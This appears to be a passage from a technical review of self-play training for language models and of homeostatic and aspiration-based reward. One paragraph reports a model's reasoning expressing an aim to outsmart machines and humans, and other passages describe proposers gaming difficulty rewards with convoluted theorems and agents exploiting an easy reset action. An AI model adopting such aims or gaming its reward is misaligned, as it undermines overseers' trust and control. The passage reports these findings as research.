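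Training starts from one program, which returns its input unchanged. In each round, the proposer sees a few earlier problems and an instruction to write a different one. For the first two kinds of problem, it writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program on that input. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses software packages that could do damage, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes the answer key. For the third kind, the proposer writes new inputs for an existing program, and the computer works out the outputs. The solver sees half of these input-output pairs and writes a program, which the system tests on the other half.

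The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. To score the proposer, the system has the solver attempt the problem several times and calculates the share of successes, p. The proposer's reward for a valid problem is

r = 1 − p, or 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

Among problems that the solver gets right at least once, this reward is highest for those it solves least often. Zhao and colleagues, however, describe it as favouring problems of moderate difficulty.

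In AMIGo, only the teacher's reward favoured harder goals. Absolute Zero trains a single network on both the problem-writing and problem-solving rewards, so the network that solves problems also learns to write hard ones, though only when prompted to write a problem. The reward for solving a problem correctly is no higher when the problem is hard.

The training improved the model on problems that people had written. A coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests. Zhao and colleagues also trained a general-purpose model of the same size, which improved from 39.8 to 46.8 on all the tests combined. It reached 45.4 when they trained it only to solve problems and prompted it to write them, so about four fifths of its improvement needed no reward for writing harder problems.

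Zhao and colleagues found several cases of worrying text in the reasoning of one model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and none in their other models. The example they quote includes an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They concluded that this kind of training still needs human oversight. The rewards depended only on formatting, correct answers and how often the solver succeeded, and did not refer to people or other machines. A few strange passages are a reason to monitor the training, but they are weak evidence that the model had acquired such an aim.

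### R-Zero: answers decided by majority vote

A computer can't check most questions by running them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore used the solver's own answers as the answer key. Their system starts with two copies of the same model and trains them separately. The proposer writes a mathematics question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward is

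r = 1 − 2 |p̂ − 0.5|

minus a penalty if many questions in the same batch have similar wording. The total can't fall below zero.

Without the penalty, the two systems' rewards compare as follows:

| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Proposer's reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (cannot occur) |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

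In R-Zero, at least one of the ten answers always matches the most common one, so the lowest possible rate is 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.2.

After a few training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and trains the solver on them with a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. The proposer then trains against the improved solver, and the cycle repeats. A later system, *J-Zero* (2026), adds a judge as a third role.

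"Success" in R-Zero therefore means agreement with the solver's most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and the solver answers 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 twice. The system records 12 as the answer and gives the proposer the maximum reward for a good question. It then trains the solver to answer 12 more often and 15 less often.

Such errors became more common as training went on. Huang, Yu and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the majority answers with those of a stronger model, GPT-4o, which they assumed was always right. The majority answers were correct for 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The design makes these errors more likely because the reward and the filter both favour questions on which the solver's answers are divided, and majority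 answers are less reliable for those questions.

A 4-billion-parameter solver's average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Huang, Yu and colleagues regard the declining accuracy of the answers as a potential bottleneck, though they did not show that it caused the fall.

### Whether the problems really get harder

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which is based on R-Zero's code, trains the solver for ten steps on each new set of questions. The solver's accuracy dropped sharply whenever a new set was introduced. The new questions were harder for the solver at that point, but measuring their absolute difficulty requires a model that is no longer learning, like the saved learners in the ACCEL experiment.

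Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the questions Absolute Zero writes get harder during training. They sampled 800 questions evenly from different points in training, all of which required the solver to predict a program's output. Two fixed models, the fully trained one and the original it started from, answered each question eight times. Success rates were lower on questions from later in training, so the proposer had learned to write harder ones. The trained model also wrote longer answers to these later questions.

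In R-Zero, the solver saved after the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, 53% of the second round's and 47% of the third's, judged against GPT-4o's answers.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison over five rounds with a modified version of R-Zero. The last column below shows the success rate of the solver used to train the proposer to write those questions.

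| Questions from round | Untrained model | Solver after round 1 | Solver the questions were written for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 47.0% |

This matches the toy model, in which the current solver keeps succeeding about half the time while fixed models do worse on later questions. The toy model also gives a rough estimate of how much harder the questions became. On its scale, raising difficulty by 2 lowers success from 50% to about 12%. The drop from 55% to 41% corresponds to a rise of about 0.6, and the untrained model's drop from 47.5% to 39% corresponds to a rise of only about 0.3. With 200 questions per round, each percentage could easily be off by several points, so the downward trend is more reliable than any single step.

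Chae and colleagues then tested whether Absolute Zero would work better if the proposer aimed for a success rate of 50%. They replaced its reward with R-Zero's formula, which gives less credit for problems that the solver rarely solves. Final accuracy on the validation problems fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains probably come from other parts of its system. Aiming for 50% had worked best for Shi and colleagues, but they were choosing from problems that people had written. Chae and colleagues' single comparison within one system can't establish which success rate is best in general, but it shows that no single target works best everywhere.

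They also questioned how much the harder practice had taught the model. With only a few attempts per problem, the trained model solved more test problems than the original. With many attempts, the original did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Chae and colleagues argue that this training can only make a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. If they are right, the original model limits what the solver can learn, however hard its practice problems become.

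### Theorems that are hard for no good reason

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide some of the clearest evidence on why progress stalls. They ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies had and measured progress on problems that the proposer had not written.

They worked in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. They started with 5,000 math problems, from school to undergraduate level, that software had translated into Lean. They then removed those that another model classified as unprovable because of a translation error, and aimed to solve as many as possible of the remaining 3,323 target problems. Every role began as a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained extensively on Lean.

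In each round, the solver attempts every target problem eight times. For each target the solver has never solved, the proposer writes one related but simpler theorem, which the solver also attempts eight times. Lean checks all the proofs. The solver then learns from its correct proofs, but only on problems where at most half of its attempts succeeded.

The proposer's reward has two parts. The first is a difficulty score, 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded. This score is set to 0 if the solver never succeeded or if s was among the highest 30% in that round. The second part comes from a copy of the model called the Guide. It grades the theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it contains redundant assumptions (1 if it does and 0 if not). The Guide's score is

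relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

or 0 if the complexity is 3 or 4. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and this is not among the round's highest success rates. If the theorem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions, the reward is 0.75 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 4.5. If the conclusion's complexity is 3 instead, the reward is 0, however hard the theorem is to prove.

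To find out what the Guide contributed, Bailey and colleagues removed it and rewarded the proposer for difficulty alone. The proposer still received the target problems, but its theorems became convoluted. Eventually, more than 80% had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' values.

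This may have happened because a statement of the form "A or B or C" is true whenever any one of its parts is true. Adding irrelevant alternatives to a provable theorem therefore leaves it provable, but the longer statement may confuse the solver and make some attempts fail. The difficulty score rewards provable theorems that the solver often fails to prove, even if proving them doesn't require more advanced mathematics.

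This is *empty difficulty*, where the solver often fails a problem but practising it does little to help with anything else. The failure rate measures how hard a problem is. To tell whether that difficulty is useful, researchers need to test whether practice helps the solver on other problems, which Bailey and colleagues could do with their fixed set of targets.

The drift towards convoluted theorems was striking but did limited damage in this experiment. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the share of target problems solved over time and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about gaps smaller than 1.1 percentage points, and this gap is 1.6. The version without the Guide still did substantially better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the target problems alone.

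The results were much worse when the proposer also did not see the target problems. It still wrote many difficult but solvable theorems, as its reward required, yet the solver did no better on the targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Rising difficulty alone therefore did not make the practice useful. A later section discusses using human examples and outside tasks of this kind to anchor self-set goals.

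Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the 3,323 problems in 4 million attempts. Self-play with both the targets and the Guide solved almost 10% of those, although it had 8 million attempts. After about 200 rounds, it had also solved more of the target problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the model could solve in four attempts each. The small model had trained on those same problems, so this does not show that it is better at mathematics in general. But the result does suggest that well-chosen practice problems can help a model improve past a point where ordinary training gets stuck.

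Another sign that the practice was useful comes from the last 300 target problems the solver proved. As the solver got closer to proving each one, more of the related theorems became suitable for training. We would expect this if those theorems were stepping stones, but it could also happen simply because the solver was improving at that kind of mathematics.

People still had to decide what counted as a good theorem. Bailey and colleagues repeatedly read the generated problems, looked for flaws and changed the Guide's instructions to score problems with those flaws lower. The Guide did not learn during training, but they expect it would have to for the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone changes as the solver improves.

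### When the proposer or solver stops changing

Progress can also stall if the proposer doesn't learn. When Bailey and colleagues kept the proposer fixed, the solver soon learned to solve most of the problems the proposer could write, and the number of useful practice problems fell from round to round. The solver still did better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than with a proposer that learned, even one without a Guide.

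This can be reconciled with Absolute Zero, where training the proposer made little difference. In that comparison, the proposer and solver were the same network, so the proposer still changed as the solver learned, even though it received no reward of its own. It also kept seeing examples of newer problems. Bailey and colleagues' fixed proposer was a separate network that never changed.

The solver can also become too predictable. In one experiment, Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, another common learning algorithm for language models. The entropy of its attempts collapsed, and it began to produce nearly the same proof every time. It then tended to solve a problem either in all eight attempts or in none. The proposer gets zero reward in both cases, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The combined system ended up no better than CISPO without self-written problems.

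Many problems remain unsolved when the difficulty stops rising, whereas GoalGAN runs out of goals because the agent has mastered the maze. The solver's attempts no longer vary enough for it to succeed occasionally on problems just beyond its ability. Chae and colleagues also saw entropy fall during Absolute Zero's training, though it fell more slowly in a 3-billion-parameter model when the proposer received no training.

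### The same problem in different words

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so it can miss questions that repeat those from earlier rounds or require the same reasoning in different words.

For example, one question might describe a farm whose chickens and rabbits have a total of 20 heads and 56 legs. Another might describe a car park with a total of 20 bicycles and cars, with 56 wheels altogether. The questions share few words, but both lead to the same pair of equations, with the answer 12 and 8, so a solver that practises both is practising the same method twice.

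Li, He and colleagues found that such repetition increased under R-Zero, even though questions appeared to be getting more varied as measured by its own penalty. They had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it judged equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%.

R-Diverse changes how the system measures repetition. Another model translates each question into a short program that solves it, replacing details such as animals or cars with general variables. The system turns this program into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares that list with the lists for all earlier questions. The proposer loses reward if a question is too close to any single earlier one or to the earlier questions on average. The solver also trains on some old questions each round so that it keeps the skills it has learned.

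With the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average score on mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 in the third of five rounds and fell to 42.9 by the last, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. R-Diverse improved in every round and reached 52.6. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero ended at 53.1 and R-Diverse at 56.5. When Li, He and colleagues removed R-Diverse's memory of earlier rounds, the smaller model reached only 49.6.

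Like R-Zero, R-Diverse takes its answers from majority votes. Its steady improvement suggests that unreliable answers do not necessarily cause a decline, at least within five rounds.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, tackles the same problem with a map of mathematics. The method, called Prism, groups about 12,500 existing competition problems into 128 regions by similarity of meaning. During training, it keeps a running count of how often the proposer's questions fall into each region. If n is the count for a question's region and n̄ is the average count over all regions, the proposer's reward is

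r = g(p) × (1 + 5 e^(−n/n̄))

where p is the share of the solver's answers that agree and g(p) measures whether the question's difficulty is suitable. The value of g is 1 when p is 75%, falls to 0.375 at 50% and 0.625 at 90%, and is 0 outside that range.

For a question with p at 75%, the reward is 6 if its region is unexplored and about 2.8 if the region has been visited an average number of times. The higher reward for unexplored regions pushes the proposer to spread its questions across mathematics instead of repeating a few types that reliably earn a high reward. A question outside the permitted range of difficulty earns nothing, even if it is the first in its region.

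Prism outscored five other self-training methods on six of seven mathematics tests, and beat R-Zero by about 4 percentage points on one set of competition problems. Mishra notes that the method is not strictly free of outside data, because the map comes from problems that people collected. Prism also favours much easier questions than Absolute Zero does.

Variety and difficulty can change independently. A proposer might make its questions harder in every round while covering less and less of mathematics. A solver trained on them could get better at a narrow group of problems and worse at the rest. Its average success rate on the proposer's questions would not reveal the decline.

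### A theorem about growth without a ceiling

These stalls come from particular ways of rewarding proposers and training solvers. In theory, self-play can continue indefinitely. Chen and Li (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that, under certain conditions, the number of theorems a system can prove grows exponentially with the number of training rounds.

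They model mathematics as a network in which each point is a theorem and links connect theorems of similar difficulty. In each round, the solver trains on theorems with known proofs. The proposer then moves from those theorems to randomly chosen neighbours. If the solver succeeds often enough on a new theorem, repeated attempts will produce a proof, and the theorem joins the training set for the next round.

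The result depends on five assumptions:

- **A starting set.** The system has a supply of theorems with known proofs, such as elementary school problems.
- **Reliable training.** After enough practice on theorems of some kind, the solver can prove nearly all theorems of that kind with a success rate of at least p. The share on which it may fall short is ε, which more training data can make as small as necessary.
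- **No sharp jumps.** For every solver of the type considered, success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2. A solver that succeeds at least p of the time on one theorem therefore succeeds at least p/2 of the time on its neighbours.
- **Known neighbours.** The proposer can list all the neighbours of any theorem.
- **Good connections.** The graph is connected and contains infinitely many theorems, each with a finite number of neighbours. Every finite group of theorems also has enough links to theorems outside the group.

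The last condition is the strictest. In the simplest case, where the proposer chooses every neighbour with equal probability, it requires a constant κ such that

(sum of the numbers of neighbours in the group) ≤ κ × (number of links leaving the group)

for every finite group. The smaller κ is, the better connected the graph. After t rounds, the number of theorems that the solver can prove with a success rate of at least p is then, with high probability, at least

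C × [ (1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)) ]^(2t)

where C depends on the starting set. This grows exponentially as long as ε is less than 1/(2κ²).

Suppose the theorems form an infinite tree in which each has three neighbours. A connected group of n theorems has n − 1 links inside it. Adding up the links of each theorem gives 3n, which counts each inside link twice, so 3n − 2(n − 1) = n + 2 links lead to new theorems. This is always more than a third of 3n, so κ can be 3. The guarantee requires ε to be below 1/18, or about 5.6%. If ε is 2%, the guaranteed number grows by about 7.7% per round and doubles roughly every nine rounds.

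If the theorems form a single endless line, even a group of a thousand neighbouring theorems has only two links that lead outside. No value of κ works for every group, so the theorem does not guarantee exponential growth.

The process can also need more starting theorems the more rounds it runs, because the system discards some new theorems in every round. In the worst case, the number of starting theorems needed for each one that survives grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε) per round. With ε at 2%, the number is about 7.5 after 100 rounds, while the guaranteed number of provable theorems has grown about 1,600-fold.

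Two of the assumptions exclude obstacles that real systems face. One is that there are infinitely many theorems, so there is no hardest level to reach. But a real model can read only statements up to some maximum length. Bailey and colleagues, for instance, limited each sequence to 8,192 tokens, or word fragments, which allows an enormous but finite number of theorems. The other assumption rules out sharp jumps, and so excludes the gaps in difficulty that caused long plateaus in the earlier analysis of training on fixed mixtures of problems.

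Even if the conditions hold, the theorem concerns only the number of results the solver can prove, not their depth or value. Chen and Li point out that the growing collection could consist of related and unimportant results, such as increasingly complex arithmetic problems. The convoluted theorems in Bailey and colleagues' experiment would also count toward that number.

Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few links of something the solver can already prove. If two solvers each know six theorems, but one solver's theorems all lie in the same cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second solver has more new results within reach. Their improved proposer favours neighbours that increase this variety. This addresses the same weakness as R-Diverse and Prism, but it still depends on how well the links represent real mathematical relationships.

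### How far small models can show a limit

Larger models gained more from self-play in Absolute Zero, but not in R-Zero. In Absolute Zero, coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average. The smallest levelled off on tasks like those it had trained on, while the other two kept improving after 200 training steps. Factors other than size also mattered, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points.

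In R-Zero, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained the most on mathematics tests, about 10.6 points at its best. Peak gains were about 6.5 points for both the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models and 5.5 for the 8-billion one. In R-Diverse, too, the 4-billion-parameter model gained more than the 8-billion one, 10.0 points against 7.3. The smaller models started from lower scores, so they had more room to improve.

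However, larger models trained with R-Zero tended to decline later. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, one with 1.7 billion scored about the same after the first and second rounds and then declined, and one with 4 billion peaked after the third. Smaller models also levelled off early in *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains language models to use software tools through self-play. But even the 8-billion-parameter R-Zero model that Li, He and colleagues tested was declining by the fifth round.

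Most of these experiments used openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and many lasted only a few rounds. They identify several ways rising difficulty can stall or stop being useful, but they do not show a ceiling for frontier systems, which use larger models and far more computing power.

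## A fixed set-point compared with a target that rises

Self-play can keep producing harder problems as long as the solver keeps up. A body's target for temperature or blood sugar, by contrast, stays roughly fixed. Some researchers have modeled reinforcement learning rewards on this bodily regulation, and the total reward an agent can collect from them has a strict upper limit. If the target rises, the limit still holds only when the reward counts each rise as a loss.

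### Reward as relief

Most reinforcement learning models take the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a source for it, based on a theory that Clark Hull made prominent in the psychology of the 1940s. Each variable that the body regulates has a *set-point*. The *drive*, D, is the distance between the body's present state and the set-point, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

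r = D(before) − D(after)

If a variable has a set-point of 10, an animal at level 7 has a drive of 3. A meal worth 3 units brings it to 10 and gives a reward of 3. A second identical meal would take it to 13, raising the drive from 0 to 3 and giving a reward of −3. The goal is satiable, and overshooting it produces as much drive as falling short by the same amount.

Keramati and Gutkin usually make the drive grow faster than the distance from the set-point. If the drive is the distance squared, one unit of food lowers it by 11 at level 4 (from 36 to 25) but by only 1 at level 9. The same food is then worth more to a hungrier animal, which is consistent with experiments on rats.

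A rising level is weak evidence of a rising target, because an agent with a fixed set-point may move away from it on purpose. In one experiment, animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this behaviour in simulation with a fixed set-point, since a small early deviation prevents a larger one later. A rival theory explains it by a set-point that shifts when the body expects trouble.

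The theory covers only rewards that depend on a regulated variable. Keramati and Gutkin leave rewards for novelty as an open problem, so the theory omits much of what motivates an autotelic agent.

### The limit on total relief

Adding up these rewards over T steps gives

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Each drive value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum *telescopes* to the initial drive minus the final one. A drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the initial drive, D₀. An animal that goes from 7 to 9, slips back to 8 and then reaches 10 earns 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, the same as if it had gone straight from 7 to 10. Keramati and Gutkin pointed out that the undiscounted total depends only on the start and the end, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) states the upper limit explicitly.

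The limit on total reward holds even when the animal gets hungry again. If its level falls from 10 to 6 overnight, it loses 4, and breakfast gives the 4 back, so its total never passes 3 however often it eats. Metoyer's simulated agents work the same way. They have three needs that grow at every step, and they lose reward as the needs grow. Each need starts at 0.5 and the drive is the sum of the squared needs, so total relief in an episode cannot exceed 0.75. Agents can still exploit such a reward. When Metoyer added an easy action that reset the needs, agents learned to get through a locked door to a goal in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the action, even though solving the task would have earned more reward.

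The limit on total reward disappears if any reward is not offset by a matching loss. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus, T, whenever the food is unusually tasty, whatever the animal's state. An animal that eats such food and then burns it off returns to its original state but keeps the bonus. After n cycles it has gained nT, which has no upper limit. Raising the set-point can have the same effect.

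### Raising the set-point

Suppose the set-point rises by 2 each time the agent reaches it. The agent starts at level 7 with a set-point of 10, and it is at level 30 when it reaches the tenth raised set-point. The definition of reward now has two readings, and how much reward the agent has earned depends on which one is used.

In both, the drive before a step is the distance from the current level h to the current set-point h*. The *uncharged* version measures the drive after the step against the same set-point, and the rise happens off the books:

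r_t = |h*_t − h_t| − |h*_t − h_t+1|

The *charged* version measures it against the new set-point, so the deficit that the rise creates counts as a loss:

r_t = |h*_t − h_t| − |h*_t+1 − h_t+1|

| Step | Level | Set-point | Uncharged reward | Charged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 to 10 | 10, then 12 | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Next nine | Up 2 each time | Up 2 each time | 2 each, 18 in all | 2 − 2 = 0 each |
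| Last | 28 to 30 | 30, no further rise | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 3 + 20 = 23 | 3 |

The uncharged total grows by 2 with every further rise, without limit. The charged total still telescopes, because the drive at the end of one step is always the drive at the start of the next. It stays at 3 however many times the target rises, provided that the agent has met the latest target. The telescoping argument holds for a moving set-point as long as the total includes every change in the drive.

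Whether the total reward is bounded depends on whether the jump in drive from raising the target is subtracted from it. Without that subtraction, the total is higher by the sum of all the jumps in drive that set-point changes cause, and it is unbounded when that sum is unbounded.

However, the reward can be bounded without the target being bounded, and vice versa. In the table, the agent ends at level 30 under both versions, but a charged target could continue to 300 or 3,000 while the total reward stayed at 3. If the set-point instead alternates between 10 and 12, with no charge for the changes, an agent that follows it earns 2 for every move, up or down, and can collect any amount of reward without going above 12.

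If an agent could influence its own set-point and rises carried no penalty, it would gain by repeatedly raising the set-point to levels it can reach. A penalty for each rise would remove that gain. Most of the autotelic systems described so far do not penalize the agent when a new goal is harder than the last. As with the arm and its block, the absence of a penalty alone gives the policy no reason to seek harder goals.

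### What discounting changes

These totals leave out discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. With a fixed set-point, discounting makes the total depend on the route. Without it, an animal at 7 could starve itself down to 0 and then eat up to 10 for a total of −7 + 10 = 3, the same as for going straight to 10. With γ = 0.9, the detour earns −7 + 0.9 × 10 = 2, while going straight to 10 still earns 3.

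Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result. For any path that ends at the set-point, the discounted total is

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The first term is fixed, so the agent gets the most reward by keeping the later drives as small as possible. Seeking reward and keeping the body stable then become the same task. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) stress in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that this equivalence depends on discounting. The agent can still never get more than D₀, as before, and Metoyer proves this limit for any discount rate.

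With a rising set-point, discounting has different effects on the two versions. The following table uses the same example.

| Reward | Ten rises, no discounting | Ten rises, γ = 0.9 | Endless rises, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncharged | 23 | 14.7 | 21 |
| Charged | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Charged, with the new drive multiplied by γ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The uncharged total now has a ceiling of 21, even if the rises never stop. This ceiling comes from discounting, not from the agent being satisfied, because every additional rise still adds something. With γ = 0.99, the ceiling would be 201. It also depends on the rises staying the same size. If each rise were 20% larger than the one before, its discounted value would be 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the previous one's, and the total would again have no limit.

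In the version that penalizes rises, discounting turns each rise into a small net loss, because the agent is penalized for the new deficit now and regains that amount a step later. With endless rises, it keeps only 1 of the original 3. An agent that foresaw this would do better to stop at 9.9, just short of the point that triggers the first rise, and keep 2.9. Penalizing rises can therefore give an agent a reason to avoid reaching its target.

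The reward in the last row, D_t − γD_t+1, removes that reason. It connects homeostatic reward to *potential-based shaping*, an older technique for giving a learner hints without changing which behaviour is best. Shaping assigns each state a number, its potential, and adds a reward of γ times the new potential minus the old one. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that these additions change an episode's discounted total only by a term for the first state and a term for the last. If the potential is minus the drive, the additions sum to D₀ − γᵀD_T, and the agent neither gains nor loses if its target is raised along the way.

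In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended this result to potentials that change over time, the closest published analogue to a charged rise. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the conditions. In a task that never ends, the potentials must stay within fixed bounds. If they depend on something besides the state and the time, the guarantee holds only when the agent's state includes that information. A set-point that rises whenever the agent meets it depends on the agent's history, so the state would have to include the current set-point. A set-point that rises forever also violates the bounds, because the drive at any fixed level grows without limit. If each rise is the same size, however, the last term still shrinks to zero, because γᵀ falls faster than the drive can grow.

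### A set-point that rises with use

Keramati and Gutkin assumed a fixed set-point, but suggested that one that adapts to experience might explain drug tolerance and addiction. Keramati, Durand and colleagues built that model in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (2017). In it, cocaine raises an internal variable, probably related to dopamine activity, which brings the animal closer to its set-point. Each dose also raises the set-point slightly, which partly reopens the gap. The set-point slowly falls again during abstinence.

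The model explains a well-known pattern in rats that press a lever for cocaine. With one hour of access a day, their intake stays low and stable. With six hours, it climbs over days to a level 200% greater. In the simulation, the 23 hours between one-hour sessions are enough to undo each session's effect, but the 18 hours between six-hour sessions are not. With six-hour access, the set-point therefore starts each day higher than the day before, and the animal needs more of the drug to stay near it, partly because the body clears cocaine faster at high concentrations. At three hours a day, the simulated effects of the session and the recovery balance, so this schedule would not start an escalation but would preserve one that had already happened.

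The researchers tested one part of the model on 21 rats by cutting the dose to one-eighth midway through a session. The rats pressed the lever in a brief burst, then settled into a steady rate. The burst fits an animal that aims for a set-point and is suddenly well below it. Earlier models, in which the animal takes a dose whenever its drug level drops below a threshold, predicted no burst. The test supports the idea of a set-point but provides little evidence on whether the set-point rises. The evidence for that is the model's fit to the longer experiments.

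The model limits how far the set-point can rise, on the grounds that no biological variable can grow forever. Its simulations cap the set-point at twice its starting value.

### Levels of aspiration

People also raise targets that have nothing to do with the body. In 1944, Kurt Lewin, Tamara Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears reviewed a decade of experiments on the *level of aspiration*, the result a person sets out to reach on a familiar task, knowing how they did last time. Someone who has just thrown six rings out of ten onto a peg might aim for seven. People usually raised their aim after a success and lowered it after a failure. Lewin and colleagues explained the choice as a compromise, because a harder target makes success more attractive but less likely.

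In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people can't compare every option, so they examine options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) quotes Simon's "vague principle" that this standard rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. The fall ensures that a person who finds nothing acceptable will eventually accept something. Simon added that a persistent searcher may instead widen the search and keep the same standard.

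Wall turned this into a simulation of managers in an organisation. When the managers' decisions depended heavily on one another, their aspirations oscillated instead of climbing steadily, and sometimes dropped below zero, so that a manager would accept a change for the worse.

A common formula for an adapting aspiration level appears in Chasparis (2018), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata*. After each round the level ρ moves a fixed fraction ν of the way towards the latest payoff u:

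ρ(new) = ρ + ν(u − ρ)

If the payoff is constant, the level settles at that payoff. For example, if the level starts at 6, the payoff is 10 and ν = 0.2, the gap of 4 shrinks by a fifth each round and is about 0.43 after ten rounds.

Chasparis applies the formula to players who learn by repetition. In one game, two players earn 5 each if both choose A and 4 each if both choose B, but a player who chooses A while the other chooses B gets only 1. Ordinary learners can end up with the safer B. Players with aspirations learn less from payoffs below their aspirations, and in the long run they settle on A. Their aspirations cannot rise above 5, the game's highest payoff.

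For the aspiration level ρ to keep rising, the payoff u has to keep rising too, for instance because a higher aspiration makes the agent perform better. Suppose u = 5 + kρ, where k is the improvement from each extra unit of aspiration. The level stops moving when u = ρ, which happens at ρ = 5 / (1 − k) if k is below 1.

| k | Where the aspiration level goes (ν = 0.2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Settles at 5 |
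| 0.5 | Settles at 10 |
| 0.9 | Settles at 50 |
| 1 | Rises by 1 every round, without end |
| 1.1 | Rises faster and faster |

Aspiration can therefore keep rising indefinitely only if k stays at 1 or more, so that each rise in aspiration brings at least an equal rise in performance. Near the limits of someone's ability, k must fall, and the aspiration level settles. Chasparis also confines the level to a fixed range, which would stop the rise in any case. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) lets an agent's aspiration adapt in each situation but keeps its overall target fixed.

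If a rule raises the standard after success but, unlike Simon's, never lowers it, the standard rises to the first level the agent can't reach and stays there. The target is bounded, but the agent falls short of it from then on.

### Bandura's objection and the control-theory reply

From the late 1980s, the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that theories of drive and feedback describe only half of human motivation. If people acted only to close the gap between a standard and their performance, they would stop once they had closed it. In his account, people first create the gap by adopting a demanding standard, then work to close it, and often adopt a higher standard after they succeed. For example, a runner who has covered ten kilometres in under 50 minutes might start training for 48.

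Control theorists accept that people raise their own targets but deny that this takes a second kind of process. William Powers, who replied to Bandura in 1991, had long described behaviour as a stack of feedback loops in which higher loops change the set-points of lower ones. The runner may want to qualify for a race that requires 45 minutes. Adopting a target of 48 minutes widens the gap for the lower loop but helps to close the gap for the higher one. Similarly, a generator that holds a learner's success rate at 50% makes the tasks harder as the learner improves.

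The earlier example shows why the dispute is hard to settle by observation. An agent at level 7 with a fixed set-point of 30 has an initial drive of 23, and it earns 23 by reaching level 30. The other agent earned the same total from a set-point of 10 and ten uncharged rises. The two agents behave alike up to level 30.

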